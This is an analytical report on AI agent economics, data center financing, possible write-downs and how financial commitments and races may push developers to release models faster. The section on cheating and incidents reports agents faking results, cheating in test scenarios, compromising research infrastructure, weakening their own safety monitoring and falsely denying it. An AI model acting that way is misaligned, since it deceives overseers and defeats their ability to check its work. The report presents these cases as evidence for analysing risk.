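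The average project was worth about $600. To apply the formula for the gain to these scores, suppose each attempt costs $150 in computing and $50 to check, and a freelancer does the project for $600 whenever the agent fails. At a 16.1% success rate, trying the agent first costs the client an average of $103 more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it saves $48. The agent has to succeed a third of the time to break even, and the best model passed that point between July and November if its costs were similar to these. The saving is still only 8%, because the client pays to check every project and pays a freelancer for most of them.

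Two findings from July suggest that checking agents' work will stay expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI ones, which overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about 2.5 times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model. The Center also found that how long a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it, so a manager can't check only the long projects and trust the short ones.

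A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that agents can do 41.3% of remote work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI can do a whole profession. An architect, for example, also has to find out what the client wants and deal with the planning office.

Agents are doing longer tasks at work, but people still often have to step in. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of users of Codex, its coding agent, gave it a task in May 2026 that would take a person over an hour. Among OpenAI's own researchers, agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to classify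 which tasks had succeeded, so its success rates may have the same upward bias as the Center for AI Safety's AI judges.

### Cheating and incidents

Some failures are worse than poor work because the agent hides them or gets around a rule. The security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents in *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). Across 25 test scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

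Similar behavior has occurred outside tests. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), agents in two later cases took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. This affects the cost of checking because a reviewer who relies on the agent's own report, or on monitoring the agent can change, may catch less than the formula assumes.

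Fable 5.2's 4.1% cheating rate comes from tests whose designers choose scenarios in which cheating is possible and tempting, and most real tasks may offer no such opportunity. If each of the 200 billion agent-hours were one task and every task resembled the test scenarios, that rate would mean 8.2 billion cases of cheating a year. If one task in 10,000 resembled them, it would mean 820,000.

The estimate could also be too low. Real tasks can last longer than tests and give agents access to more systems, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than at work. A count of cases gives a skipped formatting rule the same weight as a disabled monitor. The rates are more useful for comparing models, since Gray Swan tested every model on the same scenarios. A buyer has good reason to prefer a model that cheated in 0.8% of runs to one that cheated in 62.8%.

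The 19 published incidents can't be converted into a rate either, because OpenAI published them without a count of comparable tasks. The list also includes only cases that somebody noticed, so a developer that looks harder for misbehavior will report more of it.

A usable rate would have to come from carefully checking a random sample of real tasks. If reviewers examined 10,000 tasks and found no cheating, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.03% (three divided by the number of tasks). Over 200 billion tasks, that would still allow up to 60 million cases. Lowering the limit to 1 million cases would take a sample of 600,000 tasks with no cheating. At an hour of review each, the sample would cost about $30 million, which is tiny compared with $1 trillion of revenue. Getting customers to open their work to reviewers would be harder, and the reviewers would need enough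 skill to spot a faked result.

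## What happens if the revenue falls short

Required revenue is the amount data center owners need, not a forecast of what customers will spend. If customers spend less, owners and lenders earn less than they planned, and some lose money. Gartner expects customers to spend $4.9 trillion less through 2030 than owners need.

### How the gap can close

The gap can close through higher sales, slower building, lower returns, write-downs or public support. The amount of AI in use depends on which of these happens.

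Higher sales usually mean more AI in use. At $5 an agent-hour, the missing $4.9 trillion would pay for about 22 million agents running around the clock for five years. If sellers raised the money by charging $10 an hour, the same revenue would pay for half as many agents.

Slower building reduces the amount of AI and narrows the revenue gap, but the revenue needed falls by a smaller share than spending does. On the spending path used earlier to reproduce Gartner's total, owners need about $9.1 trillion in revenue through 2030. If they held spending at $1 trillion a year from 2027, they would spend about a quarter less by the end of 2030 but still need about $7.6 trillion, because they would still be paying for what they had already bought. With fewer chips for sale, rents would stay higher.

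Some companies have kept the option to slow down. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said the company was confident it would find uses for the capacity it was building in 2026 and 2027, but could expand or cut its plans for 2028 and later. She also said that others had offered Meta several times what it had paid for its computing, so in July there was no sign of a shortfall.

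Owners could also accept lower returns. But on the same assumptions, they would need $5.6 trillion in revenue through 2030 just to get their money back, $2 trillion more than Gartner expects customers to spend. Some owners would therefore lose part of what they paid.

Low returns discourage new purchases but don't lead owners to switch off chips that are already running. The table shows what the owner of the one-gigawatt campus needs if it only rents out machines.

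| What the owner receives | Revenue per year | Rent per chip-hour if every hour sells |
|---|---|---|
| Its money back and a 10% return | $9.2 billion | $2.50 |
| Its money back and a 5% return | $7.8 billion | $2.10 |
| Its money back and no return | $6.5 billion | $1.80 |
| Running costs only | $1.2 billion | $0.30 |

At any rent between $0.30 and $1.80, the owner loses money on the purchase but keeps the chips running.

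Public support would let companies keep more capacity open or build more, with taxpayers bearing part of the loss. Governments could guarantee loans, buy computing or rescue a failing company. American states already exempt data center equipment from some taxes and offer cheaper electricity, although some have recently begun withdrawing part of that help, according to 许.

### Write-downs and the specialist GPU clouds

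A company writes down an asset, or records an impairment, when the asset can no longer earn back its value on the company's books. Suppose a rack of chips costs $4.8 million and should last six years. After two years, its book value is $3.2 million. If rents have fallen so far that the rack will bring in only $0.5 million a year after running costs over its remaining four years, it is worth about $1.6 million to an investor who wants a 10% return. The owner writes off the other $1.6 million and keeps the rack running.

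Such losses can appear late in a company's accounts. US rules first compare an asset's book value with the total cash it is expected to bring in, without discounting. A rack expected to bring in $0.9 million a year for four years passes that test because the total is $3.6 million, although the same investor would pay only about $2.9 million for it.

Gartner says that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could face impairment by the end of 2030 if companies keep spending at the current pace. Gibson adds that the amount at risk could pass $4 trillion through 2032, and that Gartner doesn't expect owners to reach a 12% return before the end of 2032.

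These amounts measure exposure, and actual losses would probably be much smaller. On the spending path used above, owners would have AI assets worth about $4.7 trillion on their books at the end of 2030. Writing off $3.5 trillion would remove about three-quarters of that value, including much of the value of buildings only a few years old.

Gartner expects specialist GPU clouds to suffer first. Large cloud companies can fund AI from their other businesses for years, while the specialists need their chips to earn money soon. Suppose a specialist and a large cloud company each buy $10 billion of chips and expect them to earn $2.6 billion a year after running costs. The specialist has borrowed $8 billion at 10% and owes its lenders $2.1 billion a year for five years. If rents fall and each company receives only $1.8 billion a year, the specialist can't pay its lenders. The large company earns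 a return of less than 3% but can stay in business.

The specialists also pay more to borrow. *Data Centers*, the slides for a talk by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), calls them the weakest link in the credit chain. It reports that in February 2026 S&P rated CoreWeave B+, four levels below investment grade, and Microsoft AAA. Oracle is in between. In July, S&P cut its rating to one level above junk and warned that demand could reverse if model developers fail to raise money, according to The Stack.

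Gartner predicts that more than 80% of the specialists will stop operating independently by 2030, partly because it expects spending on rented AI computing to grow only from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. Those figures must leave out much of what developers pay, because Anthropic alone owes $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, in the year from September 2026. The specialists' debts are a better reason to worry about them than the size of this market. A specialist may lose its independence by selling itself to a larger company, which would keep its chips running.

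### Who loses at Meta's Hyperion data center

Meta's two-gigawatt Hyperion campus shows how owners, lenders and tenants can divide a loss. In October 2025 Meta sold 80% of the project to funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm. The joint venture, called Beignet, borrowed $27.3 billion against assets worth $30.4 billion. The owners' stake, or equity, is therefore only $3.1 billion, including Blue Owl's $2.5 billion.

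Meta (2025) announced development costs of about $27 billion for Hyperion, covering buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Chips are separate, and at the prices of the one-gigawatt campus, filling Hyperion with them would cost Meta another $58 billion or so. How long the chips last therefore directly affects Meta but not Beignet's lenders.

Suppose the cash the campus can earn falls permanently, and its value falls by the same percentage. Before any payment from Meta's guarantee, the losses look like this:

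| Fall in cash flow | Value of the campus | Owners' equity | Shortfall for lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30.4 billion | $3.1 billion | None |
| 10% | $27.4 billion | $0.1 billion | None |
| 20% | $24.3 billion | None | $3.0 billion |
| 30% | $21.3 billion | None | $6.0 billion |

A 10% fall wipes out nearly all the equity, costing Blue Owl's investors about $2.4 billion and Meta about $0.6 billion. The lenders still get their payments. The project's debt cover is estimated at about 1.15, meaning it should have $1.15 of cash for each dollar of debt payments due. A 10% fall in cash would leave nearly $1.04, and the project would run short only if cash fell by more than 13%.

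Weak demand for AI wouldn't cut the campus's cash flow right away, because Meta is the only tenant and has to pay rent even if the campus is half empty. Meta also bears the cost of construction delays and overruns. The risk for the owners comes every four years, when Meta can leave rather than renew its lease. The last renewal would run until 2049, when the debt matures.

If Meta leaves, the venture sells the campus. Under a residual value guarantee, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap, if the sale price is below a set minimum. For example, if the minimum is $20 billion when Meta leaves and the campus sells for $14 billion, Meta pays $6 billion. Beignet set the guaranteed amounts high enough to repay the debt, so lenders lose money mainly if Meta can't pay. S&P rated the bonds A+, one level below Meta's own rating. Blue Owl's funds and Meta's small stake therefore take losses first, then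 Meta through its guarantee, and lenders last.

Meta can give a strong guarantee because most of its money comes from advertising. Other guarantors are more closely tied to AI. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes a deal that uses chips for Anthropic as collateral. Broadcom, which manufactures the chips, has promised to cover the shortfall if the chips sell for less than the debt. Epoch AI says such promises from Broadcom and Google make the debt cheaper and attract more investors. But if AI demand collapsed, Broadcom would lose chip sales just as lenders asked it to pay. Chicago Booth compares Broadcom to the bond insurers that failed investors in the 2008–2009 crisis.

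### Why the obligation is hard to see

Meta's balance sheet leaves out Beignet's debt because Meta owns only a fifth of the venture. It also leaves out most of what Meta would pay to keep the debt safe. Under US accounting rules, Meta counts later lease periods only if renewal is reasonably certain, and the guarantee only if a payment is probable. Van Nieuwerburgh puts both thresholds at a likelihood of about 70%.

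Suppose Meta sees a 60% chance of renewing and a 40% chance of leaving. Neither reaches 70%, so Meta records neither obligation, although it will certainly face one of them. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum". Fortune (2026) quotes the rating agency Moody's making the same point about the large cloud companies.

The rules allow all of this. Meta discloses the arrangement in its notes, and its auditor, EY, listed it as a key audit matter in the annual report, according to gmt8press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026). Li says that the structure lets Meta reconsider its needs every four years and that the guarantee shrinks over time. Meta pays for that flexibility because Beignet's debt costs more than Meta's own borrowing would. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the difference at 1.2 percentage points, or $5.7 billion over the life of the debt.

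He thinks the arrangement also protects Meta's share price, because investors pay more for software companies than for companies with heavy debts and many buildings. A careful analyst should add the $27.3 billion to Meta's debt, since Meta will either pay the rent that repays it or cover most of any shortfall. Verdict (2026) reported that Meta has since used the same 80/20 split with the investment firm BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas.

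### Railroads, highways and fiber

Investors have lost money on infrastructure booms before, but people often kept using the infrastructure. Van Nieuwerburgh compares the booms by average yearly investment as a share of US GDP. His estimates changed considerably between March and the autumn of 2026.

| Boom | March 2026 estimate | Autumn 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Highways | 1.6% | 1.1% |
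| Electrification | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Telecom and internet | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8% | 3.6% |

AI ranks first in both columns, but the exact ratios are unreliable. The AI figure is also the only projection in the table. If companies built only half as much, which Greenstein considers plausible, AI spending would average about 1.8% of GDP, below the railroads' share.

After the panic of 1893, courts appointed managers to run railroads that owned about a quarter of American track, and the trains kept running. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, filed for bankruptcy in 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and a Singapore company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Its shareholders lost nearly everything, but the cables stayed in place. Highways are useful only for comparing size, because governments paid for them and no shareholders could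 lose money.

AI would leave less behind than the telecom boom did. Buildings and power supply make up only about a third of the cost of an AI campus, or about 1.2% of GDP a year in the autumn estimate, which is close to what was spent in the telecom boom. The other 2.5% or so of GDP buys equipment that lasts about six years. Telecom companies left much of their fiber unused for years, and it still worked when demand caught up, but a chip bought in 2027 and left in a warehouse until 2033 would be nearly worthless.

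If owners bought the same number of chips every year for six years and then stopped, half would be left three years later and none after six. The buildings would still be useful to later users. A company that refilled an old one-gigawatt campus with new chips would spend $28 billion, compared with $41 billion for a new campus, and would need about $7.6 billion a year in rent instead of $9.2 billion. This assumes the old building can power and cool the new chips, which Van Nieuwerburgh says is uncertain.

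### Why a loss can put more agents to work

Suppose so many campuses open that their owners could sell only half of their chip-hours at the $2.50 rent they need. The owners compete for customers until the rent falls to $1.33 and they sell 90% of the hours. A one-gigawatt campus then brings in $4.4 billion a year. That leaves $3.2 billion after running costs, but recovering the purchase price with a 10% return takes $8.0 billion a year.

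The owner goes bankrupt after two years, and a buyer pays $14 billion for a campus that cost $41 billion. At that price, $4.4 billion of revenue a year gives the buyer a 10% return, even though the chips have only four years left. The first owner and its lenders lose about $21 billion. But if each busy chip runs 1.4 agents, as in the earlier example, the campus runs about 530,000 agents at a time, compared with 295,000 if rents had stayed at $2.50.

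The extra agents come from low rents, and the bankruptcy lets the campus stay open at rents that could never have repaid its first owner. The result also depends on customers buying far more when chips get cheaper. A rent cut of $1.17 per chip-hour saves about $0.84 per agent-hour, which is 17% of a $5 price but only 6% of the $15 spent by a customer who checks all the agent's work. Cheap chips therefore help most when developers are training models or companies let agents work unchecked.

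Mergers could weaken the effect, because a few large companies that bought most of the failed specialists could keep some chips idle to hold rents up. In a study that Hong quotes, Gartner advises companies that build AI products to prepare for volatile prices and for developers withdrawing models.

Losses would also make it harder to finance new chips, so the number of agents could rise at first and then fall below the level companies had planned. Better software could delay that fall. Epoch AI's growth figures imply that the same amount of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If that continued for three years while half the chips wore out, the remaining chips could run nearly three times as many agents as the full set does now. Software would probably improve more slowly if developers had less money for research, but a financial crash could still leave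 more AI agents at work than there are today.

### What officials have said about risk and rescue

Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, called the risks to the economy and financial stability "moderate" in early 2026. Their paper, *Financing the AI boom*, said the boom would last only if AI firms met high earnings expectations. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had warned of a growing risk of a sharp fall in markets, citing the high share prices of AI companies. Both assessments came before most of this year's increase in spending.

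Van Nieuwerburgh also thinks it is too early to call AI a risk to the whole financial system. On Brookings' podcast he asked whether a bust would look like 2001, when share prices crashed but banks were mostly fine, or 2008, when banks failed and credit dried up. He estimates that investors have lent about $1.4 trillion through structures like Hyperion's, and that banks hold $700–800 billion of it. A 10% loss would cost them $70–80 billion, which is painful but small next to American banks' capital of more than $2 trillion. The bigger danger is that a few banks could bear most of the losses, and nobody can currently tell which ones.

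The vehicles that failed in 2008 had financed long mortgages with short-term loans, which lenders stopped renewing. A sudden collapse is less likely now because Hyperion's debt lasts as long as the leases meant to repay it. PREA Quarterly (2026) reports that large bond sales of this kind have eased worries about many loans falling due at once, but that some chips still lose value faster than their leases run. Lenders also struggle to judge such loans because, as SemiAnalysis explains, chip rental deals are mostly private.

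A bust could hurt the economy even if every bank survived. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," Van Nieuwerburgh says in Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*. If the five largest companies halved their $800 billion in yearly spending, the direct cut would equal about 1.3% of US GDP. The effect on US output would be smaller because much of the money pays for imported chips.

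In November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested that federal guarantees could help pay for chips, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that if one developer failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

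Some people doubt that the government could stay out. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, predicts that Washington will end up holding the risk on data center debt. He cites Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, who expects the leading AI developers to ask the government to nationalize them because their legal liabilities will be too large for private investors. Van Nieuwerburgh proposes that regulators record who owns, lends to and guarantees each large project, so that they can find concentrated risks before a downturn.

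Sacks's argument works for a developer, whose customers can switch to a rival and whose rented chips can serve someone else. It works less well for a bank, because a failing bank can cut off credit to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

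## How financial commitments could weigh on release decisions

A revenue shortfall would hurt model developers as well as the companies that build data centers. A developer must pay for the computing it has ordered even if customers spend too little to cover it, so it has an incentive to release new models quickly and widely. The strength of this incentive depends on how much the developer would lose by being cautious and how much it could lose from a careless release.

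### What each kind of caution costs

A developer can delay releasing a finished model, release it on time but only to some customers, or put off training the next one.

If it releases the model later, the fixed payments fall due anyway and older models keep earning. The developer loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in:

cost of delay = quarterly revenue × share the new model adds × weeks of delay ÷ 13

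OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would add 20%, or $2 billion a quarter, releasing it six weeks late would reduce OpenAI's revenue by about $0.9 billion.

| Revenue the new model adds | Two weeks late | Six weeks late | A full quarter late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.15 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| 20% | $0.3 billion | $0.9 billion | $2 billion |
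| 50% | $0.8 billion | $2.3 billion | $5 billion |

A common mistake is to count all of OpenAI's sales for the six weeks, which gives $4.6 billion, five times too much.

The 20% is a reasonable assumption. OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that attributes the rise to new models, price cuts and a push into AI agents. If new models produced two-fifths of the rise, they added about 20% to quarterly revenue.

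OpenAI's adjusted operating loss that quarter was $10.9 billion, so a six-week delay would have increased it by about 8%. The loss also overstates how fast OpenAI is using up its cash. In the first quarter it had an operating loss of $9.3 billion but used only $3.7 billion of cash, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, and it held more than $73 billion in cash and securities.

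The delay costs more if customers leave for good. If a rival took a tenth of the new model's business and kept it for two years, OpenAI would lose another $1.6 billion, for a total of $2.5 billion.

A restricted release costs less per week than a delay but may last longer. Suppose OpenAI releases the model on time, but only to vetted customers who provide 30% of the extra revenue. It would forgo about $108 million a week, compared with $154 million if nobody got the model. If the restriction lasted more than about eight and a half weeks, it would cost more than the six-week delay.

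Delaying training also delays the release, so it can cost the same $0.9 billion, though the loss comes later. It may also leave chips idle. If half of OpenAI's planned $50 billion computing budget for 2026 goes to research, and a fifth of that half goes to one training run, the chips for that run cost nearly $100 million a week. Leaving them idle for six weeks would waste about $0.6 billion, but a developer could reduce the waste by using most of them to serve customers or run smaller experiments.

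The three also reduce different risks. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites METR's argument that testing just before release is inadequate because risk arises earlier, during development and internal use. Delaying a release while the developer's staff use the model protects customers and the public from misuse, but not from what the model might do inside the company. Delaying training postpones both risks.

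### How commitments create pressure

By delaying a release, OpenAI would forgo the same $0.9 billion in extra revenue whether it owed its suppliers $5 billion or $50 billion in fixed payments, so a developer with plenty of cash should ignore such payments when it picks a release date. These payments matter when they change how much a delay saves, when the developer might run short of money, or when the people deciding have something else to lose.

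**Take-or-pay contracts** can more than double the cost of delaying a release. OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 39% in the first quarter. If OpenAI paid for computing only as it used it, it would avoid most of those direct costs during a delay, so losing $0.9 billion of revenue would leave it only about $0.4 billion worse off. If it had committed to pay for the chips whether or not it used them, it would lose nearly the whole $0.9 billion.

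**The need to keep raising money** can make a delay cost more than the lost sales. Suppose a developer worth $850 billion sells $50 billion of new shares, which gives the buyers 5.6% of the company. If a delayed model makes investors value the developer 10% lower, the buyers get 6.1%. The larger stake costs the existing owners about $5 billion, even if the delay hasn't changed the company's long-run prospects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, OpenAI's second-quarter results disappointed some shareholders, although revenue had grown 18% in three months.

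**Quarterly reporting** adds deadlines once a company lists its shares. Anthropic calculates its run-rate mostly from the last 28 days of usage fees. If a new model immediately raised usage by 20%, releasing it four weeks before the end of a quarter would lift the run-rate at quarter-end by almost 20% but the quarter's revenue by only 6%. Managers who publish both numbers have a reason to release before the quarter ends.

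**Staff pay in shares** gives employees a personal stake in release decisions. OpenAI's third-quarter pay in shares was $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). An employee with $5 million of shares loses $250,000 if a delay cuts the price by 5%, but $2.5 million if a serious incident halves it. Employees who must hold their shares for years therefore have a reason to favor caution, while those who can sell next month have a reason to favor speed.

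Suppliers and lenders also depend on the developer's sales. Cloud companies that invest in developers earn money by reselling the developers' models. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that frontier developers in effect borrow the cloud companies' credit standing to get data centers built, and that repayment of long-term debt then depends on a few tenants. A supplier that needs the developer's payments to repay its own lenders has a reason to press for a release, and can do so by offering or withholding capacity. It may also prefer caution, because a scandal would reduce the value of its stake in the developer. Fortune (2026) quotes a warning from the Bank for International Settlements that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing". Such a pullback would make it much harder for a developer to delay a release.

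### Why a firm that owes money may take bigger risks

Economists have long argued that shareholders of a heavily indebted company gain from risks its lenders would refuse, because shareholders keep the profit if a gamble succeeds, while lenders bear much of the loss if it fails. Jensen and Meckling set out this argument in *Theory of the Firm* (1976).

Contracts to buy computing power can have the same effect. Suppose a developer owes suppliers $10 billion at the end of the year and can either release a model now or test it first. Releasing now carries a 20% chance of an incident that drives customers away.

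| | Release now, no incident (80%) | Release now, incident (20%) | Release now, average | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money the developer has | $14 billion | $2 billion | $11.6 billion | $12 billion |
| Suppliers receive | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8.4 billion | $10 billion |
| Shareholders keep | $4 billion | $0 | $3.2 billion | $2 billion |

Testing first leaves more money in total, but shareholders do better on average if the developer releases now, because the suppliers take the loss if there is an incident. If the developer owed nothing, its shareholders would prefer to test, since they would get $12 billion, compared with an average of $11.6 billion from releasing now. They would also prefer to test if the developer had another $20 billion in cash, because it could then pay its suppliers even after an incident.

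The danger arises when a developer is close to running out of money, and the total size of its contracts is a poor measure of that. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand in October at $131 billion, before its stock market listing. Even with no revenue, that would cover the $70.7 billion due in the following twelve months nearly twice over. The leading developers therefore have little reason today to take risks whose losses would fall on their suppliers, but their incentives could change quickly if sales stalled while payments kept rising.

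Even a developer with no debt can shift losses onto others, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a model caused $3 trillion of damage, most of the loss would fall on victims. Anthropic warns in its filing that the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### What race models add

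A developer may also hurry because a rival might win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability, a random number between 0 and μ, minus the safety level it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so e measures how much it minds losing.

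Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the winner's AI is safe with probability s. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case out of n, the number of teams, in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

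with a maximum of 1. The model contains no debts, but they can enter through e. A developer that could cancel its contracts and carry on as a smaller company might have an e of 0.5. If its contracts would bankrupt it after a rival won, its e might be 0.9.

| Three teams, μ = 1 | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% |
| e = 0.9 | 0.37 | 63% |

The model assumes that only one team can win, that safety always slows a team down and that no customers leave an unsafe developer, so its percentages aren't forecasts. With e still at 0.9, removing one of the three teams, as a bankruptcy might, lowers the chance of disaster from 63% to 44%. Armstrong and colleagues also find that the teams are safest when none knows any team's capability, including its own. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so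 a leader takes few precautions if public test scores show it is barely ahead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model that can be used to compare impatience with the desire to win. In the model, three developers go through a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. They finish the period in 18 months when racing and would take 69 months under a common rule. At racing speed, each extra month would lower the total hazard, the model's running sum of catastrophe risk, by 0.083.

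Developers in Gan's model discount future money by only 0.25% a month, and each counts only a third of the danger it adds. Together, these two factors explain accepting just 0.0075 of the 0.083, and the contest for commercial leadership must explain the rest. Financial pressure could make developers more impatient. At the 15% annual hurdle rate used earlier for data centers, or about 1.2% a month, the two factors would explain about 0.035, still less than half. But Gan assumed the racing speed and fitted the strength of the contest to match it, so the model can't show that real developers race mainly to win.

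Competition among developers may also explain why they signed such large contracts. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper, models companies competing for a few dominant positions. In the model, they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or three times if demand responds less to price, and committing early through debt makes a bust more likely. The model concerns investment, not safety, but a developer that has large commitments and releases models quickly may be doing both because of its rivals, so the commitments may not be the cause of the quick releases.

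*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, companies race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita explains that companies may support industry-wide rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

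*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead companies to deploy too early to gain the advantage of being first, but also that some will wait and learn from a rival's mistakes. A company's position in the race may matter too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' choices depended on their opponent's behavior and on whether they were ahead or behind. The races were short, and the analyses behind those findings were not planned in advance. If developers behave similarly, financial pressure should be most dangerous at a company that is short of cash and falling behind.

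### Forces on the other side

A developer loses less money by delaying a release when chips are scarce. If paying customers already use all of its capacity, a new model mostly replaces work that older models were doing, and it brings in more money only if customers pay more for each chip-hour. If OpenAI's new model earned 5% more from the same chips, a six-week delay would cost about $0.2 billion instead of $0.9 billion. Anthropic's purchase of $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter suggests that capacity was tight. Delay will become more expensive if the data centers now under construction open faster than demand grows, which is also when the payments will weigh most on release decisions.

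Anthropic has reason to care about reliability because business customers can leave after a bad release, and those that pay by usage can cut back almost immediately. If Anthropic had a model that added 20% to its revenue, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.6 billion. At its October run-rate, an incident that drove away 2% of customer spending would cost about the same in a year.

But customers mostly punish failures that hurt them. A bank will drop a model that miscalculates loan payments, but it may not notice if criminals use the same model to attack a hospital. Customers can also punish caution. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for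 extra contract protections.

Control structures can protect managers who want to delay a release. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of Anthropic shares, only one of which the public can buy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. A company set up by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. According to Anthropic's filing, cloud companies and other business partners mainly hold shares without votes, which limits their power to vote for a faster release.

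Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this requirement. A lower share price would make raising money more expensive, which would bring back some of the financial pressure the structure is meant to guard against.

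The structure gives a small group the power to be cautious, but it doesn't ensure that they will use it:

- The founders own shares and agreed to the computing contracts, so they face the same payments as any other managers.
- Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body.
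- A vacant seat can matter. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reported that before the listing the trust chose four of seven directors, but one of its seats was empty. That left three trust-appointed directors and three others, with the chief executive breaking ties.
- The founders' voting control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, and shareholders can't easily predict who would then want what.

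Mowshowitz also interpreted the October filing to mean that Anthropic would slow development only if the whole industry did. But a month later, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) announced a training delay without an industry-wide agreement.

### Legal penalties and the money at stake

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million of annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

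The fine is also about a nine-hundredth of what the six-week delay would cost OpenAI, so a developer that cared only about the fine would not wait six weeks to avoid it. But the comparison is limited because the fine is for failing to publish and report, which developers can avoid at little cost, rather than for releasing an unsafe model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. It penalizes companies that break these rules but creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, as *The Conscience Fallacy* points out. The paper proposes that developers of closed models should have to prove that their models did not cause a reported harm.

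A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, and Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, July 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An auditor can find that a developer skipped a promised test, while incident reports reveal a problem only after something has gone wrong. But a yearly audit may come months after a release, so it would work mainly by making managers expect someone to check their decision.

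Even small fines may do some good. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that weak safety rules do not backfire in a model where a developer sells to businesses that compete with each other, although some economists have argued that such rules can. Published frameworks and reports can also help customers, insurers and courts judge a developer, and their decisions can cost it much more than a small fine.

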